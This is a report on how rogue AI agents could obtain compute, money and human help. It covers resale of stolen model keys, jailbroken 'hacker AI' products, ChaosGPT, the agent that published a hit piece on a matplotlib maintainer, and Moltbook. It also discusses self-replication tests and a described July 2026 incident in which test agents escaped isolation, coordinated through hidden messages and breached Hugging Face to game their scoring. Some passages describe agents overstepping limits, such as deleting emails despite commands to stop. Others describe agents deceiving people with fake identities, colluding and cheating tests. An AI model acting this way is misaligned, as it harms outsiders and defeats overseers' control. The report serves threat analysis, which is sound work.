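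Using a stolen key weakens some of the evidence that AI companies use to identify attackers, because the payment details belong to the victim. The company can still see the requests, so its classifiers may detect the attack. But closing the account cuts off a business that did nothing wrong, and the attacker can move to another key.

Heavy use of a stolen key can reveal the theft. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, told IT Brew that two billion tokens a day may show up as a spike, whereas a thief who uses far fewer might escape notice. Resellers tend to use keys heavily because they have many customers, while a lone attacker can use them more slowly.

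A thief who gets into a victim's cloud account can steal computing power as well as model access. ITmedia describes a case in which an attacker built his own AI system inside the victim's cloud, fed it the victim's data and requested more graphics processors in the victim's name. He then kept several large machines running at the victim's expense. An agent set up like this would run on a hosting company's ordinary service without the paying customer's knowledge.

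### GTG-50021 and GTG-50020

GTG-50021 is a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers who sold what they claimed was cheap access to Claude. According to Anthropic, the group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and the software it gave them stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic also describes a similar scheme in which the malicious software stayed on victims' computers, so that when they reset a stolen login it collected the new one.

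These customers had little protection. People who knowingly buy stolen access can hardly complain to the police when a seller cheats them. Buyers in ordinary criminal markets have the same problem, but buyers of AI access also can't easily check what they received. GTG-50021's customers, who thought they were getting a discount, may not have noticed that they were talking to another model.

GTG-50020, the group that moved from hotel-booking data to attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, began with a supplier that ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated. By planting instructions there, the group obtained the supplier's keys for several AI providers. It then used the keys to continue attacking the supplier and other targets at the same time. It repeated the method on the thirty companies with only small changes for each.

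The group may have failed to reach the unreleased Claude model it wanted because a customer's key opens only the models that customer may use, so even a large collection of keys wouldn't help. Anthropic is the only source for the failure, but the case suggests that the market supplies what ordinary customers can already buy and is much less useful to someone who wants a model that no customer has.

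### Free frameworks and "hacker AI"

Criminals can get attack software for free. PentAGI is a publicly available agent framework for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Such programs don't prevent use without permission, and attackers in Japan used ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI this way. Anthropic found that GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used public frameworks like PentAGI, which reproduce much of what GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese state group, had built months earlier. Honest testers need these programs, and because they are free, police have no seller to arrest.

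Criminals also sell such systems. Bitsight found one, MONST3R-AI, advertised on a restricted forum. The buyer supplies stolen keys, a spending limit and a list of targets. The seller hosts no model, so AI companies have no account of his to close. He claims, based on his own dashboard, that the system made 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight couldn't verify this, and a finding may be only a possible weakness. Bitsight thinks the tool would be effective if even a small share of the findings were real.

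Underground AI services such as WormGPT and FraudGPT promise models without safety rules. Recorded Future's *Emerging AI Threats* describes most of them as existing models that someone has retrained or jailbroken (made to ignore their rules). Researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined one service after its source code leaked. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that they found an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. It answered questions using public articles on computer security, and the advertised automatic scanning and virus-writing didn't exist.

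Buyers of these products also take risks. A breach of WormGPT in 2026 exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscriptions of roughly 19,000 users. Forum members have also been discussing a campaign that spread malware through about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories. More than 800 of these were disguised as add-ons for AI agents, so criminals who download free tools for their agents may have their own passwords stolen.

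### Interest and scepticism on criminal forums

Bitsight found that discussion of AI on the 16 forums grew by 45% over the study period, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49% and mentions of phishing (messages that trick people into giving up logins) fell by 8.5%. Mentions of AI agents and two related topics rose by 67%. Jailbreaking remained the most discussed AI topic, and discussion of open-weight models rose sharply. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank these models by how readily they comply with requests.

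Recorded Future, by contrast, found that references to guides and tools for misusing language models had dropped significantly after an early burst of interest. Its assessment is undated but probably predates the cases of 2026, because it judged complex, fully automated attacks to be beyond the best models. The two findings also measure different things. Forum members may talk less about beginners' guides because they have learned how to use AI, which is the explanation Recorded Future prefers, and more about agents because agents have improved. Bitsight itself found an 8.7% fall in mentions of WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar products.

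Forum members can be as sceptical of AI as other programmers. Mentions of "vibe coding", or having AI write programs that one may not understand, more than doubled, but in elite circles the phrase is an insult. Only about 200 of the more than 4,000 people who registered with the leaked Mistral service paid for it. The rest may have judged that it wasn't worth the money, or they may just have preferred free services.

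Counting mentions is a crude method because a few enthusiasts can write hundreds of posts, a sceptic's complaint counts as interest, and skilled criminals may say nothing in public. Bitsight notes that police takedowns and moves to private channels probably explain part of the fall in ransomware talk. Some gangs may be as active as before where researchers can't see them. Positive Technologies and ITMO University looked at documented cases instead and found autonomous or nearly autonomous action in only 5 of 55, including legal security research and tests. This suggests that people talk about agents more than they use them, although investigators often can't tell how much an agent did alone.

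### Whether a rogue agent could buy access

A rogue agent that had lost its account with an AI company could try to buy access from a reseller. It would have to find a seller, agree on a purchase in writing, pay, and enter the access key it received in its own settings. An agent that can use a messaging app and a cryptocurrency wallet could attempt all of this.

Sellers hardly check their buyers. As early as 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* described people selling stolen access to users whom AI services had banned and to buyers in sanctioned countries. Resellers have no reason to add the kind of checks their customers are trying to avoid. They also wouldn't notice anything odd in the requests, because programs send most requests to a model, whether or not a person is directing the program.

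Nobody has publicly documented a seller dealing with an agent that was acting for itself. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the seller wouldn't know, and an investigator who found the purchase would see only an anonymous customer paying for tokens. For now, the case that it could happen is based on agents' abilities and on sellers not asking who their customers are.

The agent would need money, which it would have to earn or steal unless somebody had left it some. Stolen keys also stop working. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and cancelled their keys. An agent cannot shop for a new key while it has no model to run on, so it would need a spare key and ordinary software to switch to it automatically.

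Suppose, as an invented example, that each key has a 10% chance of failing on any day and that the agent can replace a failed key by the next day if another still works. An agent with one key stops at the first failure, and the chance of that within 30 days is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. With three keys from unrelated sources, it stops only if all three fail on the same day. The chance of that is one in a thousand on any given day, or about 3% over 30 days. Three keys from one reseller would be less safe, because they may all come from the same victim.

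GTG-50021 defrauded its customers by selling them a different model from the one they expected, so they got worse value. An agent that bought the same service would itself start running on the other model. It would keep its software, notes and goal, but its abilities and habits would change, and the new model might refuse to continue or misunderstand the notes. Nobody would correct the mistake unless someone was monitoring the agent.

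The agent could also need accounts in a person's name to hold money or rent servers. GTG-50020 used bots to open accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces, got the accounts past automated identity checks and kept them for later. Anthropic doesn't report that the group sold them, but if others sell such accounts, an agent could buy a stock of them without persuading any human to vouch for it.

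### Measures against the trade

AI companies search for stolen keys, block them and ban abusive accounts. Google says it now detects leaked keys and blocks them when someone tries to use them with Gemini. These measures interrupt the trade, as Jet Night's outages suggest, but don't end it. According to 龙, some sellers promise a free replacement if an AI company bans the login they supplied.

Customers can limit the damage as well. Google recommends setting spending limits and alerts, using separate keys for different models, replacing keys regularly and strengthening login checks. It also advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a serious incident. Dan Moore of the software company FusionAuth recommends keys that expire after a short time, which would leave a thief little to sell. However, Google found one group testing stolen keys with requests too small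 to set off an alarm. In CrowdStrike's case, a limit on the rate of requests slowed the thief only after the first 200,000.

Growing demand is a likelier explanation for the rise in account prices than a shortage of good accounts caused by blocking, because the number of sellers also grew. Collier said that Google had seen only a few thefts of this kind at the start of 2026 and was now seeing a real ecosystem. Google expects the resale market to keep growing and criminals to prefer it to secretly mining cryptocurrency on victims' machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

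Even if defenders stopped all use of stolen keys, attackers could still use open-weight models, which Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate match closed ones on cyber tasks after 5 to 13 months. Blocking stolen keys would therefore keep attackers from using the newest models for some months and make them pay for their own computing.

That delay and expense still protect people besides the key's owner. Hultquist argues in 聯合新聞網's *Google 威脅情報小組警示：LLM 劫持正興起* that cutting off stolen tokens shields others from large numbers of cheap autonomous attacks. Cancelling a leaked key would also stop an agent without an owner, because it stops every program using the key, including any that nobody knew was running.

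## Hobbyists and pranksters who let agents loose

Some people set AI agents running for fun, out of curiosity or to have something to show online. Few make money from it, and they often publish what they do, so outsiders can see far more of their projects than of those run by gangs or ministries. Their accounts are less reliable than they look, though, because a prank works better if the audience believes the agent acted alone.

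### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous user told an AI agent to destroy humanity. The user named the agent ChaosGPT and ran it on Auto-GPT, a new, free framework that used OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the user gave it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and several more goals, including world domination and immortality. The user ran it in "continuous mode", in which it would keep running until it reached its goals.

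VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) describes what followed, based on a video of the run. ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then set out to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also started a second agent to help with the research, which replied that it worked only for peace. ChaosGPT drafted a plan to trick that agent into ignoring its instructions, and when the plan failed, it went back to searching the web. When VICE wrote, the run had produced only two tweets, from an account with 19 followers.

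The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* explained that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to use such weapons. Agents in 2023 planned badly over many steps and repeated their own mistakes, though models have since become far better at this. The user had also given ChaosGPT little more than a search engine and a Twitter account, and even a much better planner could not have got hold of a bomb with those.

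The user probably wanted an audience, since someone who seriously meant to end humanity would be unlikely to film the attempt. The video drew more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme. The user may also have expected the attempt to fail, so the same person might not try it again with an agent that could succeed. But this was one of the first uses of Auto-GPT, which shows how quickly at least one of a tool's many users will try the worst goal they can think of.

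### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, free charting software with about 130 million downloads a month. Coding agents had been sending the project many poor contributions. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him explaining that the project therefore required a person to take part in any new code and to show that they understood it.

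On 10 February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, describes it as a response to a task that was labelled as suitable for newcomers and might slightly improve speed. Shambaugh saw that an AI agent had written the change and closed the request. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) records that the post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping" and included claims he disputes. The agent replied to the closed request with a link to the post. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that it later backed down and apologised.

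MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free framework for AI agents that is popular with hobbyists. An OpenClaw agent starts up at intervals, reads text files that hold its character, instructions and memory, does some work and stops until the next time.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which reprints a post by Shambaugh, quotes his statement. He said he had set up the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. He told the agent to schedule its own work and to blog about it so that he could read along. When it reported a comment, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He said he had not ordered the attack or read it before publication, and that when the agent reported the angry reaction, he told it only to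 act more professionally.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, an earlier post on his site, The Shamblog, shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh also thought the research and writing had happened too fast for a person, and the style differed from the operator's misspelt prose.

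This evidence does much more to rule out a person typing in the agent's place than a person giving it orders. A ten-word message from the operator in the eighth hour would have left the same public record. Nobody has published the operator's messages to the agent, his identity is unknown, and he has an obvious reason to play down his part. There was also a chance to profit from the attention, because somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story began to spread, although Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no connection to the operator.

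Even if the operator gave no order, the agent's behaviour had human sources. Its character file, SOUL.md, described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. The file forbade it to be obnoxious or leak private information and allowed everything else. But OpenClaw's standard file invites the agent to edit its own character, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The agent had also read other agents' posts early on. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote several lines, the agent added others, and nobody watched the result closely.

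If the operator's account is true, the attack would count as uninstructed under the test that NIST, NSA and CISA use, and it arguably broke the only rule he had set. He was still careless, because he had told the agent to push back, answer critics and not ask him first, so he had little reason to be surprised by the attack.

The operator could have stopped the agent at any time, but he kept it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Everyone else had less power over it. He had switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent did. GitHub, the site where it offered its code, could have closed its account. Shambaugh could close the agent's request, but he did not know whom to complain to, and he asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. A reader of his blog reported that people were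 posting text on the agent's pages that triggers a refusal in Anthropic's models, which would have worked only while the agent was using one of them. The account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

MJ Rathbun's operator was more interested in watching the agent than in stopping it, but an attentive owner can also lose control for a while. Saito and colleagues cite another OpenClaw case from the same month, in which a user told an agent to suggest emails to delete but to take no action itself. The software shortened the agent's record of its work to save space, and the restriction was lost. The agent started deleting emails and ignored repeated commands to stop until the user physically shut down the program.

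### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw. Within days the agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans, inventing a private language and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Estimates of Moltbook's size vary, mainly because the site did not check who was registering. Fortune (2026) reported the site's own count of more than 1.6 million agents in early February, whereas Saito and colleagues cite over 770,000 within weeks of the launch. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and its *Hacking Moltbook* reports that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. A person could register millions of agents with a simple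 program, or post while posing as an agent.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. OpenClaw agents start up on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent that nobody interferes with should post at fairly regular intervals. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3.

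Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored as autonomous, 54.8% showed signs of human influence, and the rest were unclear. The method therefore classifies fewer than one in five of the 55,932 agents in the data.

Li also looked for the first account to raise each of six themes that had attracted attention. None began with an account that had a clearly regular posting pattern. Talk of consciousness, the crustacean religion and the promotion of cryptocurrency all started with accounts that posted irregularly. The phrase "my human", which many readers found touching or sinister, came from the site's own instructions to agents. The first manifesto against humanity came from an account with a middling score of 0.88. Li attributes that theme to people because anti-human content fell from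 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after a shutdown of about two days, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reached no firm conclusion about the private language.

These results are strong evidence against taking Moltbook at face value, but they don't establish that people wrote most of it. An agent may post irregularly because its computer was off or its owner changed the schedule, and an agent that posts every four hours may be posting propaganda at a person's direction. Li found no significant association between the timing and either the posts' content or the owners' profiles, which leaves the shutdown as the main check on the method, but Li's account of it is contradictory. In one passage, accounts with irregular timing return first because people had to reconnect them, while in another the scheduled agents resume before their owners do.

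Shambaugh cites Li's study as estimating that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from people posing as bots. The figure is actually the share of classifiable accounts that were irregular, not a share of activity, and an irregular account may well be a real agent whose owner prompted it.

Other researchers are more cautious. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that some content may come from people imitating agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not verify that the accounts it covers were non-human. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* says any of these "agents" could have been genuine, hijacked, scripted by a person or simply a person.

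A few people could also produce much of the activity that seemed to come from a crowd. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four, although their comments varied more than one would expect from a single operator.

Pranksters and promoters make agents look more independent than they are, and the posts that spread furthest are the most likely to mislead. If, for illustration, one alarming post in five came from an agent without prompting, and posts that people wrote or prompted were ten times as likely to spread, only about one in forty of the posts that spread would be an agent's own. Li traces several of the best-known themes to probable human involvement, and cites an investigation that found some viral screenshots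 came from marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. News reports can add errors of their own. Ars Technica retracted its article on the matplotlib case because its reporter had used AI that invented quotations from Shambaugh.

The opposite error is also possible, because an owner whose agent has done something embarrassing may blame the agent for an act he ordered. A screenshot or an apology from an owner is therefore weak evidence either way. Records the owner doesn't control, such as GitHub's log of MJ Rathbun's activity, are stronger evidence.

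The same ambiguity affects RentAHuman, a site where agents post jobs for people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes its users as coders and grifters hoping to cash in on a trend, along with people who want something funny to post. One agent's listing asked for someone to hand "my human David" a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona at 19:30. David presumably arranged this himself. Although the site was built partly as a joke, it lets agents offer payment for physical work, and an agent with no human directing it could use it the same way if it had money.

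### People who support a system because they like it

Truth Terminal, an account on X that posted a language model's output, received money from strangers in 2024. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept some control over what it posted, so it was only partly autonomous. That summer the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In the autumn someone else launched a cryptocurrency based on the account's jokes. The account promoted the coin, and its market value rose to hundreds of millions of dollars.

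Most people who bought the coin were probably speculating and gave the system nothing. Andreessen's gift is better evidence that someone will fund an AI system because it amuses or interests them. His 50,000 dollars was also a large sum for an agent. Reading 500 million tokens a month with the open-weight model GLM costs 560 dollars at the official price, so the gift would cover more than seven years of reading at that rate. However, Andreessen gave openly to an account whose creator he could identify, and it is unclear whether he would have sent money to a system that had escaped from its owner.

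Groups of users can also grow attached to a system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that many users found warmer, from ChatGPT. Users protested and petitioned, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions, as customers are free to do. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Because OpenAI never published the model's files, the campaigners could not have hidden a copy, and their campaign doesn't show whether any of them would have.

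Some users tried to spread a chatbot's persona. Posts on the forum LessWrong in 2025 described people whose chatbots, often GPT-4o, had taken on a mystical persona over long conversations. Some of these people published texts meant to bring out the same persona when others pasted them into a chatbot. The chatbot had often helped write the texts, and the people involved believed they were helping a being they cared about. These reports rely on public posts, so they can't show how common this is or how many posters were role-playing.

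Petitions, gifts and odd texts on a forum are lawful, and none of these people appears to have helped a system harm others. Their support would be a different matter if the system's owner had lost control of it, or if the supporters knew it was harming people.

| What people did | Who controlled the system | What would make it help for a harmful system |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money to Truth Terminal | Its creator | Paying the bills of an agent that defrauds people and has no owner |
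| Campaigned for GPT-4o | OpenAI | Hiding stolen model files |
| Spread texts for a persona | The companies that host the chatbots | Planting the texts where other people's agents will read and obey them |

The last line is the easiest to cross by accident. Someone may paste a persona text into a public page for human readers, but agents read public pages too. Moltbook's agents were especially exposed. Wiz found that anyone could edit any post there, and Li cites a study that found text designed to take over agents in 2.6% of the site's content. Malicious add-ons carry a similar risk, and a hobbyist who releases an agent as a joke can lose control of it to a thief.

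### Agents that copy their instructions and memory

An OpenClaw agent's character and memory are text files, so copying the agent is far easier than copying a language model. A program could copy the files to another rented computer, connect them to any model that is capable enough and start a second agent with the same goals. MJ Rathbun kept its name and character when its operator switched it from one company's model to another's.

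Members of an online forum debated in early 2026 whether such personas could spread by themselves. The member who opened the debate distinguished them from models that copy their own files, which would be much harder to shut down. This member estimated a less than 20% chance that self-copying personas would cause serious harm in 2026, not counting scams that people start. Open-weight models were still poor at long tasks, so a persona would depend on one of the few companies with a good enough model, and those companies could cut it off.

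Another participant had earlier thought that agents like OpenClaw's might get out of control within weeks or months. By the time of the debate, this participant thought the prediction had probably been wrong because the agents weren't autonomous enough, but didn't think they were far off. No single company could stop an agent that was able to switch between AI companies or fall back on an open-weight model on its own computer. The opening author agreed that agents would be much harder to stop once many different kinds existed, but replied that plenty of evolutionary lineages go extinct even though they can mutate and spread, and was unsure how big the problem would become.

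The objection about companies has weakened since. Resellers of stolen access hide a customer behind someone else's account, and the owner of exploit_agent, the system Google found attacking websites, had connected it to both local and commercial models. But nobody has documented a spreading population of personas. One quiet year is weak evidence about a forecast of "below 20%", because a quiet year was the likelier outcome even if the chance was 19%.

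Whether a persona spreads or dies out depends on how many working copies each copy makes, on average, before it stops. In an invented example, a copy lasts 20 days and makes a new one every 25 days, so each leaves 0.8 successors and a group of 100 shrinks to about 11 after ten generations. If the agent improves and makes a copy every 15 days, each leaves 1.33 successors, and 100 grow to almost 1,800. Moderate improvements in agents, or slightly slower responses from AI companies, could therefore turn a harmless nuisance into a lasting problem.

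People can sustain a persona even below that threshold. Suppose each copy leaves 0.8 successors but hobbyists release ten new copies each generation. The population settles at 50, because 50 × 0.8 + 10 = 50. Forty of those copies would have come from other copies, but all 50 would eventually disappear if the hobbyists stopped. The harm then depends on people repeatedly doing small favours, none of which would seem serious to the person doing it. The forum estimate leaves out scams that people start, although a persona that hobbyists or fraudsters keep releasing could do its damage in the same way.

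### What hobbyists are willing to do

About 17,000 people had put agents on Moltbook within days of its launch, which shows that many people will let an agent act in public if it takes little expense or effort. Their interest may not last. Of the 629 accounts that Li first classified as autonomous, 474 posted nothing during the extra days Li added to the study. A few silent days don't prove that an owner has given up, but they fit the expectation that curiosity wears off. MJ Rathbun's operator apparently stopped his experiment after Shambaugh asked him to. None of these people is known to have hidden an agent from someone who had a right to stop it.

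The harm was small, apart from the damage to Shambaugh's reputation, which he limited by answering quickly and having an audience of his own. But these cases are weak evidence of what such agents could do, because nobody gave an agent with strong hacking skills a hostile goal and left it alone. ChaosGPT's owner gave it almost no tools, Moltbook's agents mostly had nothing to do but post, and MJ Rathbun's job was to fix bugs. Someone who did set up a more dangerous agent might not want to publish the result, so the projects hobbyists make public are probably the safer ones.

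## Tests and accidents that show what agents need people for

The hobbyists' agents had few tools and mostly mild goals. In 2026, researchers and AI companies also ran agents that could break into computers, and twice in July such agents left their test environments and acted against outsiders. We can roughly estimate how much a human helper would add from what these agents did alone and what stopped them.

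### Copying a model to another machine

An agent could escape its provider's control by running a model on another machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could set this up by themselves.

Researchers instructed each agent to break into a particular server, copy a model and its software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests. Some agents ran on open-weight Qwen models and copied those models' files. Others ran on commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose files they couldn't access, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

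Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, the same rate as Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-centre graphics processor.

Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got, which lets us estimate how much a person would help just by giving the agent a login. The last column below counts only the runs in which the agent had already gained full control of the server.

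| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copy | Working copy, once in control of the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 33% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 81% | 83% |

Access would have helped Qwen3.6-27B a lot, but Opus 4.6 hardly needed it. The estimate is probably too low for the weaker models, because a helper could also install the software. In an earlier experiment that Air and colleagues cite, an older Qwen model copied itself in 70% of runs when its testers gave it direct access to the target.

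A person can also help by getting an agent to start a task it would otherwise refuse. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, and counting those runs as failures cuts their success rates to 7% and 15%. The refusals were inconsistent and depended partly on how the researchers worded the task. Anyone who has an open-weight model's files can also retrain it to refuse less.

In another test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself to one in the United States, then to Finland and then to India. It received one instruction at the start, and the whole chain took 2 hours 41 minutes. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The servers had different weaknesses, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from faults in the copies.

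Real networks are much harder than the test. Each test server had one simple weakness and no defences, and stored a login where the agent could find it. The instructions also named the server to attack, and every server in the chain had a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to agents spreading this way is probably finding such machines on the internet and getting into them.

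A human ally could remove that obstacle by renting a suitable processor for Qwen3.6-27B, which costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $720 to $1,440 a month. The researchers in effect acted as the ally by renting the machines and telling the agent where to go. They also told it to copy itself, so the experiment measured ability and not how often an agent would try this unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations by the end of 2025.

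### Persuading people to give money

An agent without a machine might persuade someone to pay for one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

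The 2,888 participants each had a text conversation with the AI or with a canvasser, except for a control group, whose conversations were about something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, an increase more than three times as large. The AI raised both the share of people who gave anything and the amount that donors gave.

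This is weak evidence that an AI system could recruit people to help a rogue agent. The participants gave a well-known charity at most a pound, which the researchers had just given them. Someone who shelters an agent has to spend months risking their own money and perhaps arrest. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants a new chance to donate and detected no effect from either the AI's or the canvassers' conversations. The sums are also small, since 1,000 conversations of about ten minutes would raise roughly £213, or 21 pence each.

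The study is more relevant to helpers who don't know whom they are helping. A rogue agent doesn't need sympathisers if it can pose as a charity or an employer. In the study's experiments on political opinions, people changed their minds more in conversations with more checkable claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were wrong.

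However, an agent posing as a person may lose some of its advantage, because long, instant replies would give it away. The AI's messages in those experiments averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. An agent that matches coached champions is still very persuasive, and it can hold many conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the same limits would reduce donations.

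### An agent that needed one person's approval

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had an unplanned test of persuasion while measuring agents' skill at cybersecurity challenges. It ran 122 attempts with seven models, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

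The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its protections against cyber misuse switched off, took the other two. The overall rate of 10 runs in 122, or 8%, is therefore probably too low for Mythos 5 and too high for most of the other models.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a free software project. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity. The maintainer didn't approve the code. The institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes in a post of 5 August, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm from them. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering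 it.

The agent could write the code and invent people to recommend it, but it couldn't approve the code. Any rogue agent will face similar barriers, such as a bank's identity check or a manager's signature, and a willing insider at one of them could help it more than a great deal of computing power. If the maintainer had accepted the code because he thought the fake identities were real, he would have helped the agent without choosing to side with it.

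This agent was trying to solve a challenge, and the maintainer was an obstacle. The case is evidence that agents will deceive people to complete a task. It is only indirect evidence about what they would do to survive, because the agent was not looking for someone to keep it running.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The more damaging accident had begun earlier the same month at OpenAI. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can find and use software weaknesses. OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet. Most of the later activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

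OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a store of software packages that many of them shared. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed such notes and some unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company fixed the weakness and resumed testing on 7 July.

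On 8 July the agents found a new way to leave messages in the store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. By 9 July some agents had reached the internet. The next day an agent posted 14 Hugging Face logins that their owners had left exposed online.

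The attack began on 11 July, when agents found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private information. They later found a way to run commands on the servers. About 700 agents took part. Within 13 hours of first running their own code on one server, they had administrator access to several of the company's server clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but in their recorded reasoning they assumed that the scoring system would also check how they got the answers.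 They were looking for a way to deceive that check, and hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so submitting the answers would have been enough.

OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The two explanations are compatible, since both describe cheating on a test, and METR had the agents' reasoning to support its version. But METR had three researchers on site for six days, relied on AI agents to read the transcripts even though it calls them often unreliable, and had to let OpenAI remove confidential details. A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong called these terms extremely restrictive and suggested that legislation might be needed to make companies accept outside investigators.

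The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, and METR found that they joined partly out of a general tendency to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. METR describes one agent that declined because it judged the activity malicious. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined in.

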